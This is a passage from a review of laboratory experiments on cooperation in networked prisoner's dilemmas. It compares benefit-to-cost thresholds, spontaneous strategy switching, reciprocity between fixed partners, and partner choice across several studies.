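On a 4 × 4 lattice, the required ratio is 14/2 = 7, not 4. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a ratio of 5 and concluded that Rand and colleagues' criterion might need revision. But the theory behind the criterion also predicts that cooperation will fail at that ratio in a population this small.

The 4 × 4 lattice in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment is unfavourable to cooperators because it is so small. A 3 × 3 block of cooperators leaves room for only one row and one column of defectors. Because the edges of the lattice join, a defector next to the middle of one side of the block also touches the opposite side. It earns €1.00, while the cooperators in the middle of the sides earn €0.90. On a larger lattice, the defector would touch only one cooperator and earn €0.70.

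The table uses the corrected condition, with average group sizes for the rings. Li and colleagues' payoffs are equivalent to a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Must exceed | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to 30–40% |
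| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2 | More than 2 | Stable |

Two results do not fit. Cooperation fell on Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice, even though the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues reply that this experiment ran each network only once and that school pupils may experiment more than older participants. The single run is a limitation, but cooperation declined in the same way on the other network, and the lattice was far larger than any of the rings.

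In Li and colleagues' experiment, cooperation lasted even though the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) only equalled the number of neighbours (k). Rand and colleagues had tested the same ratio with two neighbours and classed it as a condition in which cooperation declines. Li and colleagues present their result as agreeing with the earlier one, but it is evidence against a strict rule that cooperation lasts only when b/c is greater than k.

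Whether the 2012 lattice result contradicts the models also depends on the copying rule. Cooperators should do well at T = 1.43 under copy-the-best, but under noisy pairwise copying with four neighbours they die out once T exceeds about 1.08, even at the most favourable noise level. The experiment therefore contradicts the copy-the-best prediction, but it does not contradict the idea that a lattice gives cooperators little protection at such a high temptation.

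### Spontaneous switching

People often try a move that none of their neighbours used. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, although this figure comes from only 45 cases. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time. At a rate of 28%, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators would keep cooperating for less than four rounds on average. When Traulsen and colleagues added this much random switching to a simulation of copy-the-best, fixed and shuffled neighbours gave almost identical levels of cooperation.

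In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, compared with 14.1% otherwise. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched about 16% to 17% of the time in both cases. Rand and colleagues suggest that Traulsen's students may have switched so often because they correctly judged that the game did not favour cooperation. If so, the payoffs partly caused the frequent switching, which is then not a separate explanation for the failure.

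In an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, but cooperation did not stabilise even with four neighbours. This result is also difficult to interpret, because they did not tell players the payoffs, so players had to experiment to learn how the game worked.

In the model from *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025), a player sometimes tries the opposite strategy for a set time and keeps it only if it leads to a higher payoff. At other times it copies neighbours, favouring those who earn more. In short trials defection usually earns more, because the neighbours have not yet reacted. Longer trials give neighbours time to copy the player, so a defector loses cooperating neighbours and a cooperator gains them. Players who judge a strategy by its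 longer-term result are therefore more likely to learn to cooperate.

This applies the argument about self-defeating defection to a player's own experience, so the player does not need to compare itself with a neighbour. Hou and colleagues reproduce the direction of several experimental findings, such as fewer switches to defection when b/c is above k, but do not fit their model to particular data. They also state that Traulsen and colleagues' experiment met the condition b/c > k. It did not, because b/c was 3 and k was 4. Part of the contradiction that Hou and colleagues set out to explain therefore does not exist.

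### Reciprocity between fixed partners

Shuffling breaks up clusters, but it also prevents players from rewarding or punishing a neighbour for an earlier move. If people cooperate more with fixed neighbours, the cause could therefore be reciprocity instead of clustering. Grujić and colleagues' data suggest reciprocity, because players with fixed neighbours who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated, and this relationship reversed when neighbours changed every round.

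Reciprocity is easier with few neighbours. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a player's move makes up half of what each neighbour experiences. On an eight-neighbour lattice, it makes up only an eighth, and a player who stops cooperating with one defector must also stop cooperating with the other seven neighbours. Nearly all the fixed networks in the table where cooperation lasted gave players two neighbours. The exception is Rand and colleagues' combination of four neighbours and a ratio of 6, but they tested its stability only together with the two-neighbour combinations.

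Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play cannot explain their result, because cooperation declined in earlier experiments even though players kept the same neighbours. But in most of those experiments players had more neighbours or smaller benefits from cooperation, which also make reciprocity harder. Clusters do not rule out reciprocity either, because neighbours who respond to each other's moves will also come to behave alike. A better test would compare a ring with separate closed groups at the same payoffs. Players would keep the same partners in both, but clusters could spread only on the ring.

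Rand and colleagues also suggest that players may cooperate as long as they do no worse than if everyone defected. One cooperating neighbour is enough for this when b/c is above k, but it was also enough in Grujić and Lenaerts' experiment, where a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5, compared with 4 if everyone defected. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators never earn less than they would if everyone defected. Cooperation still declined in both cases, so this rule does not explain the disagreement either.

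*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) reports another null result. Players had fixed neighbours, and cooperation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour. According to Rand and colleagues, each player had five neighbours, the effective ratio was only 2.67, and players could not see their neighbours' payoffs. The experiment therefore tested whether people pass on cooperation, but not whether they copy successful neighbours.

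### Choosing partners

Cooperation is easier to maintain when people can choose their partners. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared networks in which players could change their links often, seldom or never. Cooperation stayed high only when players could change their links often. They preferred to cut links to defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

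Cooperators in this experiment protect themselves by excluding defectors, as in the models with rewiring. Defectors lose income because cooperators leave them, even if nobody copies their strategy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that partner choice protects cooperators, but not that their position in a cluster does.

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that players who could find new partners were less responsive to their neighbours' cooperation, although selfishness still spread. They suggest that these players cooperate to attract new partners even when many of their current neighbours defect, but that cooperators still retaliate against selfishness.

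Choosing partners also requires information about them. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that cooperation on changing networks can suffer when players have to pay for this information. People may also differ in how they choose partners. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) links behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network to extraversion, openness and agreeableness, which the lattice models leave out.
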